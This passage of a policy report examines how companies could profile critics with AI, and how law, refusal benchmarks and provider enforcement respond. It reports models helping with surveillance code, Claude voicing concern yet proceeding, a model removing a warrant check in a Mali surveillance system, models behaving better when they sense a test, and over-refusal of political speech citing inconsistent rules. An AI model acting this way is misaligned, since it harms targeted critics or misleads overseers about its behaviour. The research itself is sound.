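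On July 15 the European Commission opened proceedings against 14 states, including Germany, Spain, Italy and the Netherlands, that had not reported complete measures to transpose the Anti-SLAPP Directive, according to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026). This suggests that up to 12 states had transposed the directive by then.

The quality of the new laws varies. Giufrè reports that France protects people in domestic cases too, while Italy, which has since adopted a law, covers only cases where the two sides live in different countries. This limit excludes at least 90% of Italian SLAPPs. The Italian law also excludes criminal defamation complaints, a common way to intimidate Italian journalists. According to Scottish Legal News' *Aberdeen academic addresses European Parliament on anti-SLAPP protections*, Justin Borg-Barthet, a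 law professor at Aberdeen, told the European Parliament that several states that met the deadline had done only the minimum.

In England and Wales, the anti-SLAPP provisions that Parliament passed in 2023 cover only claims connected with economic crime, so they would not protect a newsletter about compressors.

At least 38 American states and the District of Columbia offer further protection through anti-SLAPP laws. Ohio, Idaho, Iowa and Montana all passed one in 2025. Under California's law, the defendant must first show that the suit is about protected speech on a public issue. The company must then show that it will probably win, and if it can't, it pays the defendant's legal fees. Demands for documents generally stop while the court decides. There is no federal equivalent, and federal courts disagree about how far state laws apply in the cases they hear.

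These laws protect people who have been sued, so the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed had to rely on ordinary court rules. Under the federal rules, a lawyer must avoid imposing an undue burden, and a recipient can object in writing within 14 days. The sender then has to persuade a judge to enforce the demand. A written objection seems to have been enough for Encode, but a recipient without a lawyer may not know that.

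### One list of 500 critics in three legal systems

Suppose Halvern keeps a list of 500 critics that a language model updates every week. Each entry gives the person's real name, employer, probable politics and hostility score. Sixty of the 500 work for Halvern, and some of the 60 belong to a union. Halvern has not told anyone on the list that it exists. Each column of the table assumes that everyone on the list lives in the place named at the top.

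The critics' chances of finding out about the profiling vary more from place to place than the rules on what Halvern may do to them. In the EU or Britain, all 500 could demand their files, but only those who suspected something would think to ask. In most of the United States, Halvern would not have to answer such requests.

| What Halvern does | European Union | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
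| Saves public articles and posts | Lawful if it needs them for a legitimate aim | As in the EU | Lawful |
| Unmasks pseudonymous critics from public clues | Hard to justify without a threat or a serious legal claim | As in the EU, and possibly a crime if it uses data that an organization de-identified | Generally lawful |
| Records guesses about their politics | Unlawful without explicit consent or another narrow exception | As in the EU | Generally lawful |
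| Keeps the list secret for more than a month | Unlawful, with narrow exceptions | As in the EU | Generally lawful |
| Has a model score their hostility | Probably banned if the score leads to unjustified harm; otherwise subject to the GDPR | No ban on social scoring, but data protection law applies | No general ban |
| Uses the list to punish union members | Unlawful | Unlawful; the blacklist ban also applies if the list was compiled for that purpose and, from 2027, probably whatever its original purpose | Unlawful for most private-sector employees |
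| Complains to a critic's employer | Probably breaches the GDPR if the aim is to silence an accurate critic | Probably breaches data protection law; may be harassment if repeated | Usually lawful if the complaint is true |
| Brings a baseless lawsuit | Early dismissal, but in some states only for cross-border cases | Special protection only for claims about economic crime | Early dismissal in most states |
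| Repeatedly threatens critics | A crime under national laws | A crime | A crime |
| Who could find out | Any critic who asks, and the regulator | Any critic who asks, within the limits of a reasonable search, and the regulator | Californians who ask, labor officials investigating a complaint, and opponents in a lawsuit |

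## Do language models refuse to help?

Courts and regulators usually act after a company has harmed a critic. A language model could stop some of the work before then by refusing all or part of a user's request. The most careful models refuse nearly every request that openly states an abusive purpose. They refuse less reliably when the purpose shows only in the surrounding files, and much of the work of profiling a critic shows no purpose at all.

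### Requests with a stated purpose

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarian regimes. Some scenarios concern companies. In one, someone wants to search user data for a company's critics and target them. The requests came at six levels of difficulty, from directly asking for the harmful thing at the lowest to asking for a routine change to a program whose code made its repressive purpose obvious at the highest.

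Other models graded each answer on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 meant the model had refused or had meaningfully resisted the harmful part. Hall published the results before checking any of the grades against human judgment.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all the direct requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. At the code level, all five models complied with nearly everything.

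Some of the code tasks involved critics of companies. Claude Opus 4.6 added logging to a program that gave worse answers to users it had classified as critics of the company. Gemini sped up a program that rewarded social media posts favorable to a company and penalized posts that criticized how it was run. In one case Claude flagged "a significant concern" but did the work anyway. Claude also refused to improve code for identifying political dissidents and disrupting their activities, one of the rare refusals at this level.

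By July 20, 2026, the test had grown to 103 scenarios, which its makers kept private, at nine levels of difficulty. Live in the Future's blog post *The Alignment Tax* copied the results for 20 models from the test's website that day.

| Model | Share of requests resisted, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 91.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.5% |
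| GPT-5.4 | 75.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% |

Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. Country of origin doesn't determine how well a model does, since Kimi K3 and both DeepSeek models are Chinese. An organization that wants a compliant model can still find one easily.

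Live in the Future also gives results for separate levels, but these are less trustworthy. It reports that Llama 4 Maverick resisted every direct request, which is impossible if the model resisted nothing overall. The figures tentatively suggest that some models have become better at noticing a harmful purpose in code. When the purpose emerged over several coding requests, Claude Fable 5 resisted 22 of 24, while the Chinese model GLM 5.2 resisted one of 21.

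### Plain requests to ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Ayana Hussain and Nicholas Vincent report much weaker resistance. In spring 2026, they gave the free web version of ChatGPT 55 plain-language surveillance requests and judged that it gave substantive help with 33. It helped with six of seven requests about physical surveillance equipment, but only two of seven about automated systems that monitor people and act on the results.

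One request was for a product that would secretly profile employees' psychology. ChatGPT wrote a specification for estimating how likely each employee was to resign or file a formal complaint, and how much they agreed with management. It added notes on complying with the GDPR and other laws. An employer could use such a product to identify likely internal critics before they speak up.

Some answers included a refusal but still supplied relevant information. When asked about a government tool for suppressing protests, ChatGPT said it couldn't help identify or profile dissidents, but then described how such a system would combine camera footage, phone records and social media to find organizers and map their contacts. Of the 110 answers in the wider study, Hussain and Vincent counted only three that paired a refusal with harmful material such as code, and in all three the code did less than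 the user had requested. The protest answer also reads more like a textbook summary than a working plan. A refusal therefore doesn't reliably show whether the rest of the answer is harmful.

The 60% success rate is weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves in general. Hussain and Vincent warn that they did not design the prompts as a representative sample, so any such rate applies only to the chosen set. They developed the prompts by trial and error, and one person made the final judgments about the answers. Two AI models that graded the same answers agreed with that person 84.5% to 95.5% of the time, depending on the model and its instructions.

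ChatGPT's results may differ between the two studies because Hall's direct requests were openly for repression, whereas Hussain and Vincent included tasks that an ordinary engineer might have, such as designing a camera network that recognizes faces. The free website also doesn't show which model it runs, so the model tested there may not have been GPT-5.4.

### Ordinary office work

Halvern, the fictional refrigerator company, would have little reason to tell a language model that it wanted to punish Cold Chain, the newsletter that criticizes its compressors. Its staff could ask for help with individual tasks instead, and other people make the same requests every day.

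| Request | An ordinary user | Halvern's use |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize every article about a product | An engineer looking for a fault | Keep track of Cold Chain's criticism |
| Find the names that appear in two lists | A charity tidying its donor records | Narrow down who writes the newsletter |
| Rank people by influence and attitude | A campaign group choosing whom to lobby | Decide which critic to deal with first |
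| Repair a database | Almost anyone | Keep the critics' files available |
| Draft a polite letter to a distributor | A customer with a billing dispute | Cost the writer some freelance work |

Nobody at Halvern would have to disguise anything for this to happen. The communications department would naturally ask for the summaries, a technician for help repairing the database, and a sales manager for the letter. Each might know little about the other requests, and a model that receives one request at a time has even less information. If it refused to repair databases because some of them hold files on critics, it would be useless to everybody else.

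A stated purpose doesn't help much either, because the model usually can't check it. A security officer looking for the man who threatened to wait in the parking lot with a gun would ask for his address and workplace, but so could a stalker claiming to be a security officer.

If the technician's folder also contains a memo about making Cold Chain stop, an agent that can open files could notice it before starting the repair. The purpose was similarly visible in Hall's code tasks, so the models' failures there are harder to excuse than failing to guess what an anonymous customer intends. Hall concluded that models can't yet evaluate the systems they contribute to. But Claude sometimes noticed the problem and did the work anyway, so better recognition alone would not be enough.

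### How strict should models be?

The best argument for stricter refusal is that a manager whose model never refuses doesn't have to persuade staff to help, as eBay's security chief had to. If the model refuses, the manager has to fall back on slower and more expensive methods. Hussain and Vincent expect less-skilled users to gain the most from a model's help, and those users would also lose the most if it refused.

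A refusal can be useful even if people can get around it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on Chinese censorship which found that merely making information harder to get deters many people. A refusal should likewise deter a press officer with a vague plan to "look into" a newsletter. It would do much less to stop a company willing to pay a programmer and run its own model.

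One argument against stricter refusal is that journalists and researchers use the same methods for good reasons. Someone studying harassment, for example, may need to sort accounts by politics and map their connections. If a model refused all such work, a reporter investigating Halvern would lose its help with research, while Halvern could still hire an investigator.

Refusals can also block people who are investigating abuse. According to Live in the Future, the AI company Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyze an attack on its systems in July 2026. The models' safeguards blocked the work because the evidence contained real attack code, so Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines instead. That case concerned hacking, but a journalist who gave a model a leaked file on critics might have the same problem.

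Models sometimes refuse to help the critics themselves. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, tested ten models in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, actively punish such criticism, and the other five, including Japan and the United States, don't. The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive governments and 14% of those about the permissive ones.

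The requests came from Australia, so no local censorship law applied to the user. The gap appeared only in requests for flyers and limericks. Refusal rates did not differ significantly when the Board asked for yes-or-no opinions on governments and leaders.

Some refusals cited rules that the models did not apply consistently. For example, some models' refusals cited a policy against criticizing named leaders when the subject was Xi Jinping, but the same models would write a flyer against Donald Trump. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations are unreliable, and it could not determine what caused the difference in treatment. The training data, the safety training or a deliberate restriction could each have contributed.

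Liu and colleagues ran a narrower test on ten models, changing only one feature of a request at a time. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They often refused to help organize people even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Some refusals also extended to ordinary criticism, although the models could tell criticism from organizing. The models that refused most often were not the hardest to circumvent, so frequent refusals can burden ordinary users without doing much to stop determined ones.

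Hall gives the opposing view that private AI companies shouldn't overrule elected governments about which requests are acceptable. That argument is weaker for Halvern, which is unelected. But an AI company that refused to help Halvern investigate its critics would still be judging a dispute after hearing only Halvern's side.

Strict refusal makes the most sense when a request names a critic and asks for a way to punish or silence them, since few honest users would ask for that. Refusing to write a ranking or an ordinary letter would inconvenience many people and probably stop few abusers. A model could instead do part of the job, such as summarizing Cold Chain's complaints about compressors but leaving out guesses about the writer's finances, or it could ask who will read the file.

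### What system cards measure

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a May 2026 report on how the company tested the model, covers tests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without the extra instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, the model refused 0.36% of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects. It gave a harmless answer to 97.98% of harmful requests, so about one in 50 got some help.

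These figures suggest that a model can refuse most harmful requests while refusing few legitimate ones. But they combine results from all 16 areas, so they provide little evidence about surveillance. Anthropic's own experts also chose which requests counted as legitimate. The Oversight Board found far more refusals in its flyer and limerick tests, which used older models from six companies.

A separate test covers surveillance in longer conversations, where another Claude model plays a user who pushes toward a harmful goal. In one conversation, the user wanted software to infer people's religion and ideology from their social media activity. The user first called this "predictive threat assessment" and later market analysis. Claude refused both times, replying that "a new label on the same artifact isn't a new request." It offered to help group people by interests they had chosen to share.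 Halvern might use either label for its own file, so this example is unusually close to a corporate request.

The reviewers also found that in tests of surveillance and influence operations, the model's refusals were sometimes too long, and some disclosed more than necessary. In a few conversations about influence operations, the model correctly refused at first but complied when the user kept pressing.

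Later cards report some progress. Anthropic updated the surveillance test for Claude Sonnet 5 and found that the model tended to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless answers and one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal among recent models.

The Opus 4.8 card also has a measure called "undermining liberal democracy", which Anthropic says Hall's test inspired. Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, went further and announced that Anthropic was using the test directly to train and evaluate its models. The measure covers coups, election tampering, and politically motivated surveillance, censorship or intimidation by governments, so it would not cover a company that kept files on its critics.

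A model may also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal signs of this recognition modestly increased its cooperation with misuse. A real customer could therefore get somewhat more help than models gave in the published tests.

### A better test of corporate requests

A test of corporate requests could use a company like Halvern, a named critic, and the kind of files a communications department has. It should leave out dictators and secret police.

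The method of Liu and colleagues would work well here because it changes one detail at a time. One version could be a request for a file on Cold Chain's writer, another a request for a file on the man with the gun, and a third a newspaper's request for a file on Halvern's chief executive. A model that refused all three would be no use to the security team or the reporter, but building all three without asking questions would help anyone with a grudge.

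The test should also cover a whole job. Several "employees" could ask for the summaries, the ranking and the letter, with a memo about silencing Cold Chain somewhere in the shared files. The researchers would record when the model first responded with a question or stopped, and what Halvern had received by then. A model that built the whole profile and refused only to write the letter would have done little to protect the critic, since an employee can write a letter in an hour.

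Human graders should judge at least some of the answers by their content. When Hussain and Vincent ran two standard automatic graders on four answers that combined a refusal with code, both gave them low scores for harm. Researchers should also compare the model with a search engine and ordinary office software, because a refusal protects nobody if an employee could do the job just as fast without the model.

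The test would need many requests of each type. A model that resists 22 of 24 requests scores 92%, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 73% to 99%. The test's makers should keep the scenarios secret, as Free Systems recommends, so that companies can't train their models on them. They should also include plenty of routine, harmless requests, because a model given an employer's misconduct in every conversation may detect that it is being tested.

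## What can AI providers do beyond refusal?

A refusal stops one request, but the user can reword it or try a different model. The company behind a hosted model can also set rules for its customers, compare conversations that the model handles one at a time, and close accounts. It loses most of this power when a customer runs a model somewhere else.

### What the usage policies forbid

Anthropic tells customers in *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* not to have an agent "monitor or track individuals' online activities, behaviors, or movements without notification or consent".

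| Developer | Version | Rule on profiling and surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | No attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" private or sensitive information without the person's authorization, and no scoring of people by social behavior or personal traits |
| Google | December 2024 | No tracking or monitoring of people without their consent |
| Meta (Llama 4) | April 2025 | No collecting or inferring of private or sensitive information without a legal right to do so |
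| xAI | January 2025 | No violating a person's privacy |
| DeepSeek (R1) | January 2025 | None: the license allows use "without restriction" |

OpenAI's ban on scoring comes closest to covering what Halvern, the invented refrigerator company, does when it rates its critics for hostility. Meta's rule depends on local law, so it adds little in most of the United States, where files on critics are generally legal. Anthropic's wording requires either notification or consent, so read literally, it would let Halvern keep monitoring the writer of the Cold Chain newsletter after sending a notice. It would also stop a reporter from having an agent follow an executive's posts, since few reporters announce that they do this. Anthropic's staff therefore have to decide which violations to pursue.

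DeepSeek's license for its V3 model forbade harming people because of their social behavior or predicted personality. The company dropped such terms when it released R1 a month later. The change probably made little practical difference, because DeepSeek can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded.

Several companies make exceptions for governments. OpenAI allows national security and intelligence work that it has approved, and Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies in 2024. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions in government contracts, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyzes companies' terms. Gizmodo reported that law enforcement agencies have still felt stifled by the surveillance section of Anthropic's policy.

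In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* quotes the agreed purpose as "lawful operational use". Anthropic was not among the eight, after a dispute over its contract's ban on mass domestic surveillance. Tech Policy Press notes that even Anthropic's objection covered only surveillance inside the United States, and that the safeguards OpenAI promised in its contract mainly covered US citizens. Neither the objection nor those safeguards would protect a French critic living in France.

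### What the companies tell their models

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how Claude should behave and why. It compares a business customer to a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow an odd instruction if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason, but should give less benefit of the doubt the more harm the instruction could do. By this standard, Claude should readily agree to summarize Cold Chain's back issues but not to list the writer's debts.

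The firmest limits on business customers protect the people who are talking to Claude. For example, a company may not have Claude illegally collect its users' data. Cold Chain's writer isn't part of the conversation, so Claude has to weigh the writer's privacy against other considerations.

Under the constitution, Claude should also refuse if Anthropic itself asks for something seriously unethical, and should give the company's interests no special weight when helping people. If Claude would help a reporter with a critical article about Halvern, it should give the same help with one about Anthropic. But the constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says it also trains some specialized models that don't fully fit the document.

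OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the business that built the product, then the user's. A business therefore can't switch off the top rules, under which models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance. A file on one newsletter writer is hardly mass surveillance, so the more relevant rule is that a model should not supply private or sensitive information about people, even if it is somewhere online. If the request came from OpenAI itself, the ranking would give the model less reason to object, except where the prohibitions on persecution and mass surveillance applied.

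Both documents describe what the companies aim for in training. But a model may still do the work when only the surrounding files reveal the harmful purpose, as the refusal tests showed.

### From a warning to a ban

Providers usually start enforcement by running classifiers, programs that look for signs of forbidden use, over prompts and answers. Anthropic has also described having models summarize conversations and then summarize the summaries, which can expose a pattern that no single conversation contains. This would help in Halvern's case, since its staff might ask for a summary, a ranking and a letter on different days.

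Human investigators then work out who is behind the activity. In the case of the contractor who scored foreign news, Anthropic found a second group of accounts through infrastructure they shared with the first. Two of the three Chinese "stability maintenance" operations reached the internet through the same commercial VPN exit server. The Online Citizen's *OpenAI reveals Chinese influence operation targeting dissidents through ChatGPT data* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's investigators compared a user's conversations with real-world events, such as the appearance of a fake obituary for a dissident.

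The usual result is a ban, which may extend to a whole organization. Anthropic closed 16 accounts belonging to the two Iranian surveillance units. According to ConductAtlas' *Universal Usage Standards*, the company may also take the milder step of blocking or changing Claude's answers when it judges that a request breaks the rules.

Providers also share indicators, such as account names, hashtags and server addresses, so that other companies can look for the same operators. In at least one case, OpenAI told Anthropic about a user who had returned to its service after earlier enforcement, and the tip led Anthropic to the operation producing fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

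Anthropic says it informs authorities where appropriate, but in its case studies it rarely specifies which authorities it informed or what it told them. When the customer is a state security service, reporting it to the local police would be pointless or even harmful.

### Customers with clients of their own

A provider sees less when its customer is a vendor rather than the organization itself. Suppose Halvern buys a monitoring service that sends newsletters and profiles to a hosted model. The provider can read what the vendor sends, but Halvern's name may not appear in it.

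| How Halvern uses a model | What the model's developer can see | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use the developer's chatbot | Prompts, answers and account details | Investigate and ban Halvern |
| A vendor connects its product to the developer's servers | The vendor's prompts and answers, often without the client's name | Ban the vendor, or press it to drop Halvern |
| A vendor rents the model from a cloud company | Often only what the cloud company passes on | Ask the cloud company to act |
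| Halvern or its vendor runs an open-weight model | Nothing | Almost nothing |

Some business customers also negotiate contracts under which the provider doesn't store their prompts, which leaves investigators little to examine later.

AI providers may have to guess who a surveillance vendor's customers are. In the case of S2T, Anthropic could only infer from the platform's briefings that the customers were probably in the Gulf, and it did not name any of them.

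Anthropic's policy also applies to people who use Claude through another company's app, according to ConductAtlas' *Privacy and Identity Rights Prohibition*. In practice, the provider has to rely on the vendor to enforce it, or cut off the vendor and all its clients. Cutting off the vendor is easy if it's a spyware company, but much harder if it's a large firm whose other clients only want to know when a march will block the entrance. Providers could require monitoring vendors to disclose what kinds of clients they have and to keep each client's requests separate, so that an investigator could ban a client such as Halvern without banning the vendor.

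### The system in Mali

The clearest example of a ban that came too late is Lakana 360, a surveillance platform that a consultant built for Mali's state intelligence service. Claude did most of the engineering. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three of the country's mobile operators. It can recognize a voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer secret meetings from phone movements.

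Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. The consultant had Claude remove the warrant check from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number, and set the system to keep data indefinitely. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and activists. Anthropic doesn't report whether the platform played a part in any of those cases.

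Because the system runs on local models, banning the consultant only stopped that person from using Claude to repair or extend it. To keep a working system out of the intelligence service's hands, Anthropic would have had to recognize the project while Claude was still writing the code.

### How far behind are the models nobody can ban?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index that combines several tests. For each open-weight model, he looked for the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, put the average gap since January at four months. The real gaps may be larger because, as Raschka notes, closed-model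 developers may have had private models with those scores earlier.

Profiling rarely needs the newest model. Axios notes that none of Anthropic's surveillance cases involved its most powerful models, and two of the five best setups in Wen and Li's deanonymization tests used open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that open and closed models can both do tasks that take a person less than eight hours. That estimate is based on measurements of the length of tasks models can complete, not on investigations of people, but the detectives in the dossier study needed only about four hours per case.

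According to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations*, the Chinese "cyber special operations" used DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 for monitoring, though this claim comes from the operators' own reports. Both models were already old by the fall of 2025. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but an organization that doesn't check its files may not care.

Some users switch to other models after a provider intervenes. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Axios that the team had seen operators move to open models when the company's safeguards or bans created too much friction, but he gave no numbers. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF) says the Chinese operator switched to local models after ChatGPT refused, but OpenAI could not confirm which models the campaign used. Bans, like refusals, probably work best against casual users.

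### Warning the targets and keeping the evidence

In an October 2026 commentary in Just Security, Pundyk and colleagues at Citizen Lab proposed that AI companies treat transnational repression, in which governments pursue critics abroad, as a separate threat category. They based their argument on the UN's principles on business and human rights, which call on companies to address harm they are involved in. Their proposals concern governments, but most would also apply to a company that profiles its critics.

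The researchers want providers to warn the communities that an operation targets. Google and Apple already alert users whom state-backed hackers have attacked. John Scott-Railton, also of Citizen Lab, said in NTD's *Apple, Google Alert Users to Global Spyware Hacking Campaigns* that such alerts "impose costs on cyber spies" and often start investigations. But Apple can contact an iPhone owner directly, while an AI company may know only a name in somebody else's prompt, so the researchers suggest notifying communities in languages and formats they can understand.

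A notice can also do harm. The operators may learn from it that someone has discovered them, and a warning sent to one of the ten Chinese citizens whom Claude's guidance named for "control" could itself attract the police. A provider that misread an ordinary background check would frighten someone needlessly. These risks are smaller with Cold Chain. The provider could tell the writer, without revealing how it found out, that a company had tried to identify them. The writer could then stop mentioning trade shows.

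*Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* recommends that providers detect misuse by looking for a combination of social media monitoring, geolocation, inference of political leanings and profiling of personal vulnerabilities, rather than relying on the vocabulary of repression. These four activities aren't independent. If they were, and each appeared in 2% of accounts, all four would coincide in about one account in six million. A political campaign might monitor posts, locate voters and estimate their views, so detection would have to depend mostly on the search for vulnerabilities. Halvern's staff would probably escape such a filter unless they asked about the writer's money troubles.

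The researchers also want providers to keep detailed records, including evidence of who was responsible, for later lawsuits and criminal investigations. The Chinese version of the same summary, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), adds that the researchers acknowledge disagreement over what to preserve, which depends on each country's law. It reports finding no public reply from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI to the proposals by November 8.

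Privacy is the main objection to keeping more records. Briefly's *AI Chatbot Companies Should Protect Your Conversations From Bulk Surveillance* warns that chat logs hold people's most revealing information and are tempting to law enforcement, and argues that companies must insist on a warrant. Evidence of profiling also includes the profiles themselves, so hackers or a hostile government that obtained the records of the Chinese religious affairs desk would get its dossiers. A provider could reduce this danger by preserving only the accounts it has banned, encrypting the files and setting a date for deletion. Keeping everyone's conversations in case some prove useful would create an archive that critics have reason to fear.

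### When the critic's target is the provider

If Halvern uses Claude against its critics, Anthropic can ban it, but nobody can cut off Anthropic's own access to Claude. OpenAI likewise controls its own access to ChatGPT, and its staff reportedly use a special version to search for leakers. The training described in Claude's constitution might make Claude refuse an improper request from an Anthropic employee, but Anthropic also controls that training.

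Providers also hold their own critics' conversations. A reporter who uses ChatGPT to prepare an article about OpenAI gives the company a draft and perhaps the names of sources. No published evidence shows a provider searching its logs for critics. But Anthropic reported a user to the police over what he had told Claude about the company's chief executive. The American Prospect stressed that Anthropic withheld the messages. A conversation about a provider can therefore reach people who act on its behalf.

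The company had good reason to act quickly in that case, even though it was judging a threat to its own leader. The conflict of interest would be worse if the user were organizing a protest against the company or collecting complaints from its former employees, because the company could present its own interest in the conversation as a safety concern.

A provider could keep its abuse investigators separate from the staff who handle its press and its physical security, and record every search of user conversations. It could send cases in which the company is the supposed victim to an outside reviewer, who would need to see the messages themselves, not just a summary. This would let another stranger read a private conversation, so it makes sense only for cases that staff have already opened. If somebody says he has a rifle and names a target, the company should call the police first and have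 the reviewer check the decision the next day.

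## Which changes in law or policy could constrain organizations and vendors?

Laws and company rules can apply to an organization even when no AI provider can see its work, because they can cover the data it buys, the files it keeps on critics and how it treats those critics. Several such measures already exist in some places, but few have been in force long enough to judge their results.

### Notice to people with a file

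The EU and Britain already require companies to tell most people that they hold a file on them, but Monsanto's case showed how hard this is to enforce while a file stays secret. *Controlling the UK's Private Intelligence Industry* (2022), a briefing by the campaign group Privacy International, recommends that Britain's regulator follow up reports of British firms unlawfully profiling people abroad, who are unlikely to know their rights or complain.

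US lawmakers would have to create the duty. Complying would cost Halvern, the invented refrigerator company, very little, and the writer of the Cold Chain newsletter could then correct errors in the file. But Monsanto ignored the duty, so it is doubtful that many companies would comply without a real chance of getting caught.

A notification duty with no exceptions would also force a reporter to warn Halvern's executives of an investigation, and could alert the man who threatened to wait in the parking lot with a gun. European law lets countries exempt journalism, though an American law with that exemption would still face a First Amendment challenge. Delaying the notice would help with the man who made the threat. American judges already have the targets of criminal wiretaps notified, normally within 90 days after the wiretap ends. Halvern could similarly notify people when it closes their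 files, but the law would need a time limit, or Halvern could avoid giving notice by keeping Cold Chain's file open forever.

### Deleting what data brokers sell

California residents can ask every registered data broker to delete their data with a single request through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, opened in January 2026. A resident enters details such as an email address and phone number, and DROP turns each into a scrambled code, or hash. Brokers hash their own records the same way and look for matches. Since August 1, brokers have had to delete matching data within 45 days, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026).

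The first results look good. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), by early October 99% of users had had their data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100. Smalley's *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (2026) reported more than 600,000 users in late November, with an average of over 200 deletions each. Those users make up about 1.5% of Californians.

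These figures come from the brokers. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a blog series by a privacy company, points out that a broker can truthfully report a record as deleted and still hold backup copies, exempt data and anything the person gave it directly. A broker also enters the same code whether it held one detail or a full profile. In The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026), two journalists appealed for volunteers to test whether brokers comply.

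Data brokers' registrations are worth checking, since CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that some brokers have filed incorrect ones, which can cost them $200 a day. Brokers must disclose, among other things, whether they shared data with law enforcement or developers of generative AI in the past year. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that a Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late. That equals 182 days at the $200 rate, and a large broker could treat it as a business expense.

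Deleting brokers' files would make it harder for Halvern to buy Cold Chain's home address or location history. It would do little to protect the writer's pseudonym, because the agents that identify people work mainly from what those people have posted. It also wouldn't remove public records or leaked databases. The programmer Scott Shambaugh's data had been removed from brokers' files, but an AI agent still found enough material to attack him.

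A second California law covers data that Halvern has already bought. Businesses can now refuse to delete information they got from someone else. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) says this exception ends on January 1, 2027. Businesses may still keep data they reasonably need for security. This lets Halvern keep its file on the man with the gun, but it also gives Halvern an excuse to keep data on Cold Chain by calling it a security matter.

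Brokers can argue that selling facts is protected speech, as the Supreme Court's *Sorrell* decision suggests. Deletion also affects everyone who wants the data. It can remove an address that a reporter needs to find a former Halvern executive, or that a security team needs to find a stalker. But threatened employees can also file deletion requests, and they have more to gain than most people from being hard to find.

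### Licensing private intelligence firms

If private investigators need a license to work, a regulator can revoke it. Many countries license them, but Britain does not, although ministers promised in 2013 to make unlicensed work a crime. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Private Investigators* (2014), a minister expected the rules in 2015. In March 2022 the responsible authority told Privacy International that it knew of no plans to introduce them. The government opened a consultation on security licensing in December 2025, but the two proposals in UK Parliament's *Consultation on Manchester Arena Inquiry recommendations 7 and 8* (2025) concern in-house camera operators and security businesses.

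Privacy International wants licenses to cover corporate intelligence and public relations firms as well as detectives. Its briefing describes Welund, a firm founded by a former British intelligence agent. Welund reportedly sent the oil company BP updates on a peaceful climate protester, including camera footage and notes on his social media. Another firm, K2 Integrity, paid damages to five anti-asbestos campaigners after reportedly hiring an infiltrator who posed as a filmmaker. Neither account mentions a language model.

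North Dakota tried to use its licensing law against TigerSwan, which had monitored opponents of the Dakota Access oil pipeline. The state board alleged that the firm kept working after being denied a license, according to The Intercept's *TigerSwan Faces Lawsuit Over Unlicensed Security Operations in North Dakota* (2017). By October 2018 the case had cost the board $54,000, about half its budgeted annual income, and the board was delaying payment of some legal bills (Associated Press, 2018). A judge dismissed the lawsuit, and the state's highest court upheld the dismissal, according to the Associated Press' *N.D. Supreme Court Upholds Dismissal of Pipeline Security Case* (2019).

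The board had also filed an administrative complaint seeking up to $2 million. The North Dakota Private Investigation & Security Board's *Special Meeting Agenda* (2025) still listed that case in August 2025, eight years after the board first sued. A small regulator evidently can't do much against a well-funded firm.

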